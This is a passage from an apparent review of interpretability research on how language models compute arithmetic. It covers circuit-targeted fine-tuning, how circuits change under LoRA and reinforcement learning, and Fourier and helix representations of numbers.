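The audit is weaker evidence about arithmetic, because Seth and colleagues report no fine-tuning on sums or word problems. The model may also learn BoolQ too easily for the choice of components to matter. It scored 41.3%, worse than guessing, at the start of the fine-tuning experiment, but 75.5% without any training in the pruning experiment, which used a standard test program. It could evidently answer many of these questions already, so much of the gain from 41.3% to about 67% may have come from learning the expected answer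 format, which almost any part of the network could learn. Raising two-digit addition accuracy from 47% to 97%, as LoRA did in Pythia-1.4B, probably requires more than learning a format.

The budget also affects how much selection can matter. A random 30% of the weights contains, on average, 30% of the weights the selection method picked, while a random 32 of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads contains, on average, only one of the 32 that Zhang and colleagues trained. Selection can therefore make a far larger difference at 1% of the model than at 30%, and the audit did not test budgets that small.

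### Where a model computes and where to train it

Random selection does badly when the intervention removes components. Seth and colleagues also pruned 30% of the same model's heads and MLPs on BoolQ. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy when IBCircuit selected the components to remove and 51.9% when they were selected at random. Selection therefore made a large difference to pruning, but no difference to training that they could detect. The knockout of LLaMA 2's key heads also removed components, so it is closer to the pruning experiment than to the fine-tuning one.

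*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. It identified the circuit of attention heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then trained those heads, about 63 of the model's 512, on 25 to 100 examples in a related language such as Javanese. As controls, it trained the same number of heads from outside the circuit, chosen either at random or for scores near or below zero. Disabling the circuit heads lowered Indonesian accuracy by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for random heads. But training random or low-scoring heads could also improve accuracy in the new language, sometimes as much as training the circuit.

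Nur'aini and colleagues propose that training can either edit the existing mechanism or recruit heads that played little part in the task. Training the circuit heads had a different advantage, because it most consistently preserved the model's abilities in Indonesian and on related tasks. In the CircuitKIT audit, by contrast, the random mask protected the model about as well as the selected one. Both results could be right, since the two studies measured different abilities and Nur'aini and colleagues trained a far smaller share of the model, about 2.4% of the parameters.

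This question predates targeted fine-tuning for arithmetic. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied edits that replace one fact in a model with another. Causal tracing, which is related to path patching, estimates which layers store a fact by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring those layers' original activations. Hase and colleagues found that these estimates did not help in choosing which layer's MLP to edit. Edits could succeed even in layers where causal tracing indicated the fact was not stored.

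In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited facts in components chosen by different localization methods and found large differences in how well the edits lasted. Edits to the MLPs that look up a fact were more robust than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Localization can therefore help if it identifies what a component does, whereas path patching only measures a component's effect on the output. For sums, this result would favour training the MLP neurons that turn 42 and 34 into 76 over the heads that deliver the numbers, but arithmetic may not work like factual recall in this respect.

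A circuit that explains a model's behaviour well may be a poor guide to changing that behaviour. Across the ten selection methods in the pruning experiment, those whose circuits best reproduced the model's behaviour under patching tended to be the worst at choosing what to remove, with a rank correlation of −0.78. When Seth and colleagues instead stored the less important components at lower numerical precision, the patching score was almost no help in predicting how well a method would do. The −0.78 comes from one model and one task, and they warn against treating it as a general estimate.

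### The missing test for arithmetic heads

For mathematics, the nearest existing control is the random half of the heads that Shi and colleagues trained, which gave mixed results. Half the heads is also a much larger selection than 32. A direct test of Precise SFT would train three sets of heads in LLaMA2-7B on the original four collections of word problems:

- the 32 heads with the strongest path-patching scores;
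- 32 heads drawn at random from all 1,024;
- 32 heads drawn at random from the 192 in layers 12 to 17.

Every head has the same number of parameters, so the budgets are equal. The draw from layers 12 to 17 checks whether depth alone is enough, but the match is imperfect because several of the strongest heads lie outside those layers. A fourth set could fix this by replacing each key head with a random head from the same layer.

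The gradient rescaling in Precise SFT could bias the comparison, because heads spread across the whole model might receive larger updates than heads concentrated in layers 12 to 17. The experiment should omit the rescaling and tune the learning rate separately for each set of heads, using problems that are not in the final tests.

The test also needs repetition. Ten runs per set, each with a new random draw, would be enough to detect a gap of about 2 points if scores vary by about 2 points from run to run. For the key heads, some of the runs should repeat the search on new prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that circuits found with EAP-IG change when researchers resample or rephrase the prompts, and path patching may have the same weakness. Thirty runs would take a few hours at the published speed of 50 examples per second on eight A100 processors, since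 GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and the other three collections are much smaller.

Each fine-tuned model should then be tested on calculation, word problems and general ability. The calculation test would use bare sums, including some that the model got wrong before fine-tuning. GSM8K and SVAMP would test word problems, and MMLU and CSQA would test general ability.

If the key heads again reach about 27% on GSM8K and both random sets stop near 20%, the search found heads worth training. If the random heads from layers 12 to 17 also reach 27% and those from the whole model do not, depth matters but the choice of individual heads doesn't, and one could skip path patching and train any 32 heads in the middle layers.

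If all three sets reach 27%, the gain comes from training a small part of the model on suitable problems, and the search adds nothing. The key heads could still be essential to the pretrained model's sums. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds that several structurally distinct circuits can support the same task, so training might strengthen a different circuit. The random heads could even do better if the key heads already copy numbers about as well as they can.

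Results may also differ across the three kinds of test. If tuning the key heads does better than the controls on bare sums but only matches them on word problems, selection improves calculation, while most of the gain on GSM8K comes from reading the problem and planning the solution. If it matches the controls on all the mathematics tests but does better on MMLU, the benefit of finding the key heads is that it protects other abilities, as Nur'aini and colleagues found for sentiment. Equal MMLU scores would instead agree with the CircuitKIT audit, in which freezing most of the model was enough to protect those abilities.

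## How the arithmetic circuit changes during fine-tuning

Researchers measure the same parts of a model before, during and after fine-tuning, because a higher score on sums does not show which parts changed. Wang and colleagues made the most detailed series of such measurements on arithmetic, following the edges of a circuit through training. Other teams have compared single neurons or whole layers.

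### Accuracy before and after training

Wang and colleagues chose tasks that the pretrained model does badly. Earlier studies of circuits under fine-tuning often used tasks the model had already mastered, where training has little left to change. The table gives Pythia-1.4B's accuracy in percent on problems outside the training set, before and after full fine-tuning.

| Task | Example | Before | After |
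|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 12 + 7 | 46.9 | 96.8 |
| up to 200 | | 24.9 | 90.5 |
| up to 300 | | 18.3 | 79.2 |
| up to 400 | | 12.2 | 75.3 |
| up to 500 | | 9.9 | 63.6 |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 | 39.8 | 95.8 |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, … | 15.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiples | LCM(200, 400) | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| Linear functions | 5x + 201 for x = 4 | 32.0 | 100.0 |

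These gains took very little training. Each range of sums has 4,000 training problems, and each update used 32 of them. The model made two passes through the data (250 updates) for numbers up to 100 and four passes (500 updates) for each larger range.

Accuracy after training falls as the numbers get larger, perhaps because 4,000 training problems then cover a smaller share of the possible problems. If the limit applies to each operand, they cover a fifth of the roughly 20,000 additions and subtractions up to 100, but less than 1% of the roughly 500,000 up to 500. The model still solved 63.6% of new problems up to 500, so it cannot simply have memorised its training set.

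### Counting what enters and leaves the circuit

Wang and colleagues saved the model at ten points during training. At each of these checkpoints, and in the pretrained model, they used EAP-IG to find the circuit, which they defined as the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They then counted how many edges, and how many components, entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. The change rate averages these counts:

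Δ = (1/n) · Σₜ (cₜ / S₀) × 100%

Here n is the number of steps between checkpoints, cₜ is the number of edges that change in step t, and S₀ is the number of edges in the circuit before training. The same formula applies to components. In the following made-up example, a circuit starts with 20 edges and 10 components and goes through three steps.

| | At the start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Change rate |
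|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 20 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 / (3 × 20) = 30% |
| Components | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 / (3 × 10) = 10% |

The rate counts changes to the circuit at every step, so it can differ from the net change between the original and final circuits. For example, an edge that leaves the circuit in step 1 and returns in step 2 adds two changes but no net change.

In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its components. The number of changes fell from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy levelled off, which Wang and colleagues describe as convergence. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges were added and removed mainly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

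The early layers have fewer edges that could change, because each component reads only from the components before it. Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 edges, counted the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491. The first eight of its 24 layers receive about 10% of these, the middle eight 33% and the last eight 56%. This explains some of the stability of the early layers, but not why the changes concentrate in the middle layers, since the last eight layers have more edges that could change.

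Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, but they also tried full fine-tuning and two relatives of LoRA: AdaLoRA, which moves rank between matrices during training, and IA3, which trains factors that scale some of the model's internal activations. Edges changed more than components under all four methods, and the circuits stabilized as accuracy rose. IA3 produced the lowest change rates, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its small number of trainable parameters.

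The pattern also held for addition and subtraction in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the largest, had the highest change rates.

### What a changed edge can mean

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by changing the connections among existing components. Their counts are consistent with this conclusion, but also with much smaller changes.

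The gap between edges and components arises partly because each component has many edges. A circuit with 5% of Pythia-1.4B's edges has about 11,600 edges, but the model has only about 410 components, including its input and output. If the circuit used them all equally, each would have about 57 edges, and a component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges. Even randomly reshuffling the edges would therefore leave most components in the circuit.

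The cut-off can also turn small changes in score into additions and deletions. Suppose that one place is left in the circuit, and that edge P has a score of 0.101 and edge Q a score of 0.099. If training lowers P's score to 0.098 and raises Q's to 0.102, the comparison counts one deleted edge and one added edge, although both scores changed by only about 3%. If the score of an edge already in the circuit rose from 0.5 to 2.0, the comparison would count no change. And because the circuit always has the same size, every edge that enters pushes another one out, even if training weakened no edges.

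The shrinking number of changes does not rule this out, because updates early in training usually change the weights more and would push more borderline edges across the cut-off. IA3 gives another reason to doubt that changed edges are new connections. In an MLP, it can only make a neuron's contribution larger or smaller, not change the pattern the neuron responds to, yet Wang and colleagues found that IA3 also created new circuits by their measure.

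A cut-off that adapts to the task would reduce the problem. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares two definitions of a circuit in Qwen3-8B, the top 2.5% of edges and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. With the fixed size, the circuit for one task also did reasonably well on other mathematical tasks, probably because it contained edges that its own task did not need. The adaptive size reduced this overlap, and the broad separation between arithmetic and linguistic tasks remained. A model may need a different number of edges for sums before and after fine-tuning, so a fixed 5% could add irrelevant edges to one of the circuits.

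The pretrained model's mistakes also make the circuits before and after training hard to compare. Before training, Pythia-1.4B gets nine out of ten problems wrong on sums up to 500, yet the circuits for the larger number ranges had a faithfulness above 70%. Since a faithful circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes, the circuit before training mostly describes how the model produces wrong answers, while the one after training mostly describes how it produces right ones. Some edges may differ only because the model now writes different numbers. One could control for this by finding both circuits on the problems that the model solves both before and after training. For numbers up to 100, that would leave more than 400 of the 1,000 test problems.

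Repeating the circuit search on the same checkpoint with new prompts would be another useful control, since it would show how many edges change without any training. Wang and colleagues altered their prompts to check that circuits are stable, but they did not subtract this background variation from the change rate.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a more drastic change than arithmetic fine-tuning, in which a model that writes one token after another is trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. On Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the circuit's average position moved about 12 layers earlier in both pairs of original and retrained models, and resampling the prompts changed this figure by less than one layer. On a sentence-completion task with people's names,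 the circuit did not move earlier.

In one pair, the overlap between the circuits before and after training was only 0.008. These circuits contain only the top 1,000 edges and are not complete, according to the paper. Still, edges near the cutoff are unlikely to explain a move of 12 layers. Wang and colleagues report nothing comparable for Pythia-1.4B.

The edge counts appear to be somewhat informative, since CircuitLoRA uses them to choose its layers and outperforms randomly chosen layers on every task, though its learning rates may explain this. A more direct test would compare the scores of all edges before and after training, without a cut-off. If a few hundred edges gained most of the total score, that would suggest rewiring. If thousands of edges each shifted by a few percent, the apparent changes in connections would mostly result from the cut-off.

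### How strongly the answer neurons fire

An edge score cannot show what happens inside an MLP. Yu and Ananiadou looked there with comparative neuron analysis, which compares the same neuron in two versions of a model on the same prompt. They first score each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the answer:

importance = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream at the last token before the neuron adds to it, v is the neuron's output (its activation times its value vector), and w is the answer token. The method computes the probability p by applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vector, as in the logit lens. It then ranks the neurons by their importance in one version of the model minus their importance in the other.

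For "3 + 5 =" in Llama-7B, neuron 3696 in layer 28 has an importance of 0.82, so it multiplies the probability of "8" by e^0.82, or about 2.3. Setting head 17.22 to zero lowers the neuron's importance to 0.13, so it multiplies that probability by only 1.14.

Yu and Ananiadou trained 32 versions of Llama-7B, each with LoRA in a different attention layer, from 0 to 31. They used 18,000 two-digit problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and included negative results such as 3 − 5 = −2, which the original model handles badly. The original model solved 63.0% of the test problems, and all 32 trained versions did better. Accuracy was around 90% with LoRA in any of layers 1 to 9, and declined from layer 10 onwards as LoRA was placed in later layers.

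The next table shows the activations of three neurons for "3 + 5 =" in the original model and in five of the trained versions. All three neurons favour tokens such as "8" or "eight".

| Neuron | Original | LoRA in layer 9 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3696 in layer 28 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 7164 in layer 25 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
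| 5769 in layer 19 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Neuron 7164 fires more strongly in every trained version. Neuron 5769 does too, except with LoRA in layer 20, where it stays at 3.8 because it is in an earlier layer, which changes to layer 20 cannot affect. But neuron 3696, the most important of the three in the original model, fires less strongly in four of the five versions. For this sum, training seems to make the model rely less on neuron 3696 and more on other answer neurons.

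Averaged over all their test cases, the most important neurons did become more active. The table gives the average increase in percent.

| Layer with LoRA | Top 50 neurons | Top 30 | Top 20 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 42 | 49 | 57 | 59 |
| 10 to 16 | 29 | 36 | 44 | 53 |
| 17 to 30 | 2 | 11 | 14 | 28 |

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that LoRA improves arithmetic by amplifying the late neurons that favour the answer. The most accurate versions show the largest increases, which fits this explanation. But LoRA in an early layer can also influence more of the model than in a late one, so the same ordering could arise for other reasons.

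They also kept the MLPs frozen, as in the default version of Precise SFT, so the answers could improve only if some neurons fired differently. Full fine-tuning could also change the neurons' weights, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

The selection of neurons may also exaggerate the increase. Yu and Ananiadou do not specify exactly how they chose the top neurons for the averages. If they ranked neurons by the difference between the original and the trained model, as they do elsewhere, the list would favour those whose contribution rose.

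Their pruning experiment provides better evidence. They compared the original model with the version trained in layer 9 and took the top 500 neurons for each one-digit problem. They removed all other neurons from layers 17 to 31, leaving about 5%, and then trained LoRA in layer 9 of the pruned model.

| Model | Accuracy on two-digit problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 |
| LoRA in layer 9 | 89.3 |
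| Pruned to the selected neurons, then LoRA in layer 9 | 82.3 |
| Pruned to the same number of random neurons, then LoRA in layer 9 | 17.1 |

The selected neurons already existed in the pretrained model and were enough for most of the gain. When the pruning was random, training could not make up for the loss of these neurons. Neither result depends on how strongly the neurons fired after training, so the experiment supports the choice of neurons more than the claim about amplification. One could test amplification directly by holding these neurons at their original activations in the trained model and checking whether accuracy falls back to 63%.

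In the layer-9 version, all the new parameters are in layer 9, but the answer neurons in layers 19 and 25 also behave differently, so a change can appear in a different place from where training made it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes a test for this, although not specifically for arithmetic. It puts the fine-tuned model's late layers on top of the pretrained model's early layers, and also on top of the fine-tuned model's own early layers. If the late layers have a larger effect in the second case, they depend on the earlier changes. In the layer-9 version, the late layers are identical to the original ones, so putting them on top of the pretrained early layers would have no effect.

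### Teaching a model sums it could not do

Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-7B could already do some of the sums they were then trained on. Stolfo and colleagues instead chose a task that Pythia 2.8B almost always failed. They fine-tuned the model on questions with three numbers and two operations, such as "What is the difference between n₁ and the ratio between n₂ and n₃?". They used 29 question templates with 1,000 sets of numbers each, and training took about an hour on one processor. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 39.7%.

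They then repeated their patching experiment. Before training, only the last layer's MLP had a marked effect at the last token. After training, the MLPs in the middle and later layers also had an effect, as they do for sums with two numbers. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect that comes from the later half of the layers at the last token. It includes LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA that other researchers fine-tuned on arithmetic.

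| Model and task | Accuracy | Share when results differ | Share when results match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, two numbers | 59.9 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, before training | 0.9 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, after training | 39.7 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, two numbers | 97.2 | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat, two numbers | 85.6 | 33.5 | 7.4 |

Training nearly doubled the late MLPs' share of the patching effect on three-number questions, from 13.5% to 24.7%. To answer these questions, which it could not do before training, the model seems to use the same late layers that it already used for simpler sums. It is unclear whether it also uses the same neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues patched whole MLPs in this experiment.

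The new effect is less specific to the result than the old one. When both questions have the same result, the late MLPs' share falls by 87% with two numbers, but by only 45% with three numbers after training, possibly because the late MLPs also hold intermediate results. For example, 50 − 12 / 3 and 48 − 10 / 5 both equal 46, but the division gives 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so swapping an MLP that holds this intermediate result would still disturb the answer.

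The figures for the untrained model are less reliable because the patching score measures relative changes in the probability of the correct result. A model with 0.9% accuracy usually gives that result a low probability, so a tiny absolute change can produce a large score.

By contrast, Goat's starting model, LLaMA 7B, already solved 97.2% of these sums. The late MLPs' share is similar in the two models, at 36.1% and 33.5%, so fine-tuning on arithmetic barely changed this coarse profile. Goat did worse than LLaMA on division, scoring 54.0% against 88.7%, possibly because the questions differed from its training format. The test covered only sums with one-digit results because LLaMA splits larger numbers into digits. Goat's training may still have changed how it handles longer numbers.

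### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Recent models usually go through several kinds of training after pretraining, often supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind Precise SFT) measured what reinforcement learning changes. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning.

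In three pairs, that stage used PPO or GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on the model's own solutions. In the fourth, it used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on better solutions matched with worse ones from a mostly fixed collection.

For each connection between two blocks of the model, they estimated how much removing it would raise the loss, which measures how improbable the model's own solution is. They used only problems that both models in a pair solved correctly with solutions of similar length. This avoids the difficulty with wrong answers that affects the Pythia-1.4B comparison.

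The table shows results for GSM8K, using only the beginning of each solution, up to one tenth of the average solution length. Mean strength is the average size of the connection scores. Entropy is higher when the scores are more varied, and kurtosis is higher when a few connections have far larger scores than the rest.

| Model pair | Training method | Change in mean strength | Entropy | Kurtosis |
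|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +5% | 0.15 → 0.23 | 457 → 279 |
| Mistral | PPO | +12% | 0.08 → 0.15 | 421 → 307 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 0% | 0.16 → 0.18 | 522 → 453 |

PPO and GRPO strengthened connections on average and spread strength more evenly across them. DPO also spread strength more evenly but did not increase the average. The results varied with the test and solution length. For DeepSeek-Math on College Math, mean strength fell at three of the four lengths and rose by 2% at the longest.

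The researchers attribute the difference to the training data. A model that learns from its own varied attempts has to handle many ways of solving a problem, which may lead it to use connections that were underused. They also changed the training temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are, and report results that fit this explanation.

However, mean strength is an ambiguous measure. A model that is less certain of its own solution tends to have steeper loss gradients throughout, which would raise all the scores even if the model used no new pathways. The scores also cover whole solutions, which are mostly words, so stronger connections may be unrelated to calculation. All four comparisons start from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure the first change from the pretrained state.

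Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using the versions its developers released after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The problems had two-, four- or six-digit numbers, and Dalton asked for some answers directly and others with written steps.

Dalton first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect the carry. The carry is the 1 that passes to the next column when the digits of a column add up to 10 or more. The probes detected it about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, at every layer he tested.

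A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Dalton also tried to change the carry. In 42 + 34, for example, the units column passes no carry to the tens, so an intervention that made the model continue as though there were one should change the answer from 76 to 86. Swapping a learned part of the activations between matched problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 12.5% after reinforcement learning. Swapping whole activations never did. The model may spread the carry over many places, or the interventions may have missed the right one, so the experiment cannot show whether reinforcement learning changed how the model uses the carry.

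The written steps changed more clearly. Dalton gave each version of the model steps that another version had written and asked for the final answer. All three versions were most accurate with steps from the version trained with reinforcement learning. Given the same steps, the three versions did about equally well. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use steps it is given.

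Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its own steps. Blocking a single step that applied a carry changed the answer's digit in that step's column hardly more often than blocking a random step. In the version after reinforcement learning, blocking both that step and the preceding one, where the model works out the carry, changed the digit significantly more often than blocking a random pair of steps. The version after supervised fine-tuning showed a similar tendency, but within the margin of uncertainty.

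These comparisons cover only answers that the model completed. After reinforcement learning, the model often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums, so Dalton could use 291 of its problems, compared with 383 after supervised fine-tuning. The stages differ in training data as well as method, so he cannot attribute the improvement in the written steps to reinforcement learning alone.

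## Reuse of pretrained number features

Besides the circuits that compute sums, fine-tuning could reuse the vectors that represent numbers. A pretrained model has one for every number token before arithmetic fine-tuning begins. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a regular pattern in these vectors and showed that models learn addition much better with pretrained vectors than without them.

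### Numbers as waves

A token's embedding is the vector with which it enters the first layer. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 520, and each embedding has 1,600 entries. The values of one entry for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 520 form a signal, like a sound recording with the number in place of time. If the entry tends to be higher for even numbers, the signal goes up and down with a period of 2. If it depends on the last digit, the signal repeats every ten numbers.

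The discrete Fourier transform finds such patterns by writing the signal as a sum of waves and computing the height of each. Suppose an entry has the values 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 for the numbers 0 to 5. To measure the wave with period 2, which alternates between 1 and −1, the transform multiplies each value by the wave at that number and averages the products: (3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1) / 6 = 1. The wave with period 3 has the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5, and the same calculation gives 0, so the signal contains the first wave but not the second. The transform repeats this with a shifted copy of each wave to find waves that peak at other numbers.

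Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each of the 1,600 entries of GPT-2-XL's number embeddings, over the numbers 0 to 520, and combined the wave heights into one magnitude per wave. Wave number k completes k cycles over this range, so its period is 520/k. Waves 52, 104, 208 and 260, with periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, stood out clearly. These periodic directions are the Fourier features. A wave with a period of 2.5 also repeats every five whole numbers, so it helps to separate remainders after division by 5. The embeddings of other pretrained models have similar peaks.

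The same method works on a model's output, because the logits of the candidate answers 0 to 520 also form a signal. The waves in that signal show which kinds of number get higher logits.

### How waves single out 108

One of the sums in the study is "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The model combines a rough estimate that favours the numbers from 103 to 112 with a preference for numbers that end in 8, and 108 is the only number that fits both. Zhou and colleagues call these two contributions approximation and classification. Heuristic neurons also single out an answer through overlapping contributions.

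Waves can make both contributions. The next table shows four waves that all peak at 108, each with an invented height of 1, and the last column gives their sum.

| Candidate answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| 103 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
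| **108** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 3.82 |

The three short waves clearly separate 108 from neighbours such as 107, but they are equally high at 98, 108 and 118. Only the long wave separates these three numbers, and if it has the same amplitude as the short waves, it does so by less than 0.01. A real model therefore needs long waves with larger amplitudes, or several of them. For this sum, the five strongest waves in GPT-2-XL's final logits were enough to single out 108.

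If a model's long waves are too weak, its errors should be multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues gave two pretrained models four solved examples in the prompt and found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of those of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, were multiples of 10. So were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% of PaLM-2's, but they could not inspect the internal signals of these three models. This is weak evidence that the three models use waves, because forgetting a carry in column addition also produces an error that is a multiple of 10.

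### Removing waves from the fine-tuned model

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, each phrased in one of five ways. They used 80% of the sums for training and 10% for testing, and the fine-tuned model got 99.74% of the test sums right. Its logit lens predictions between layers 20 and 30 were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers made them exact. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers for one sum, and the attention output in layer 40 was dominated by waves with periods 5 and 10.

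To test whether the model needs these waves, they filtered them out. The filter replaces the output of an MLP or attention block with the closest vector whose logits contain none of the chosen waves. They classed waves numbered 50 and above (periods of at most 10.4) as high-frequency, and waves with longer periods as low-frequency. The table gives the accuracy in percent after filtering all the MLPs, all the attention blocks, or both.

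| Filtered outputs | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

MLPs thus supply most of the rough estimate, and attention contributes most to the exact last digit. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs left the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, usually with the correct last digit, while removing high frequencies from attention mostly caused errors smaller than 6. One sentence in the paper reverses the roles of low and high frequencies, but the filtering results and the rest of the text agree with the roles described here.

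The MLPs also carry some information about the last digit. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, but doing so after removing them from attention lowers it by another 51 points. Attention and the MLPs can therefore partly compensate for each other.

The results for attention do not show that attention heads calculate the last digit. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a filter defined on the answer's waves probably also removes waves that represent 15 and 93. If the heads carry the operands to the last token, filtering their output would remove information that later MLPs need. The drop to 78.4% may therefore come partly from blocking this transfer, which the studies of other pretrained models describe as the main role of attention heads.

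### The test with pretrained embeddings

The strongest evidence for reuse comes from training models without the pretrained features. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL and GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on the same sums, starting from random parameters. They then trained a second GPT-2-small with frozen token embeddings from a pretrained model and all other parameters initialized randomly.

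| Model | Parameters at the start | Accuracy after training on sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | All pretrained | 99.74 |
| GPT-2-XL | All random | 94.44 |
| GPT-2-small | All random | 53.95 |
| GPT-2-small | Pretrained embeddings, everything else random | 100 |

The GPT-2-XL that started from random values showed no sign of the short waves in its embeddings or logits. Its answers were often off by one, as they would be if it could estimate the size of an answer but not its last digit. The result for GPT-2-small was consistent across five random seeds, and the model with pretrained embeddings learned much faster.

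The fine-tuned model depends on the same periods that stand out in pretrained embeddings, and training on sums alone did not create them, which supports reuse. GPT-2-XL's pretrained embeddings already represent 15 as an odd number ending in 5 and 93 as an odd number ending in 3. Fine-tuning then only has to teach the model how to combine these properties.

The experiment shows reuse of pretrained number vectors, but not of any pretrained mechanism for addition. Every head and MLP in the successful GPT-2-small started from random values and learned from the exercises alone, so a network with good number vectors can learn to add from scratch. The experiment does not show whether GPT-2-XL kept its pretrained heads and neurons in their old roles.

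Pretrained embeddings also contain more than short waves. Zhou and colleagues found that they cluster by size as well as by multiples of 10, and the transplant carried over everything the embeddings had learned in pretraining about numbers and words. One could isolate the effect of the Fourier features by removing the waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 from the pretrained embeddings before the transplant and measuring how much of the increase from 53.95% to 100% remains.

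Two further gaps in Zhou and colleagues' study matter for fine-tuning. They mainly compared the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL with a model trained from scratch, rather than with the same model before tuning. The caption of their spectrum of GPT-2-XL's embeddings also describes the model as fine-tuned, but other pretrained models have similar spectra, so fine-tuning probably did not create the peaks. The sums also used only numbers that are single tokens, whereas a model whose tokenizer splits 108 into 1, 0 and 8 has no embedding for 108.

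### Numbers on a helix

Zhou and colleagues' main model was fine-tuned, and most of their evidence concerns its outputs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three pretrained models, without any fine-tuning, represent the operands while computing the answer. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

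In GPT-J, they found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the residual stream after the first layer, and also a direction along which the vectors of 0 to 99 lie roughly in a straight line. They added a period of 100 and modelled the vector of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100]

The bracket contains nine numbers, one for the line and two for each of the four periods. The matrix C, which is fitted to the model, turns them into a full-length vector. With a single period, the points for successive whole numbers would form a helix, winding around a circle while moving along the line. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles.

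This form suits addition because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. Each circle is like a clock with T marks. To add 15 and 93, the model would turn the hand of each clock by the angles of both numbers.

| Marks on the clock | Angle for 15 | Angle for 93 | Angle for the sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0, even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 3 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 8 |
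| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | 8 |

The four readings fit 8 and 108 equally well, so the model also needs the straight line to decide between them. The line can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to distinguish numbers that differ by 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained for addition with wraparound.

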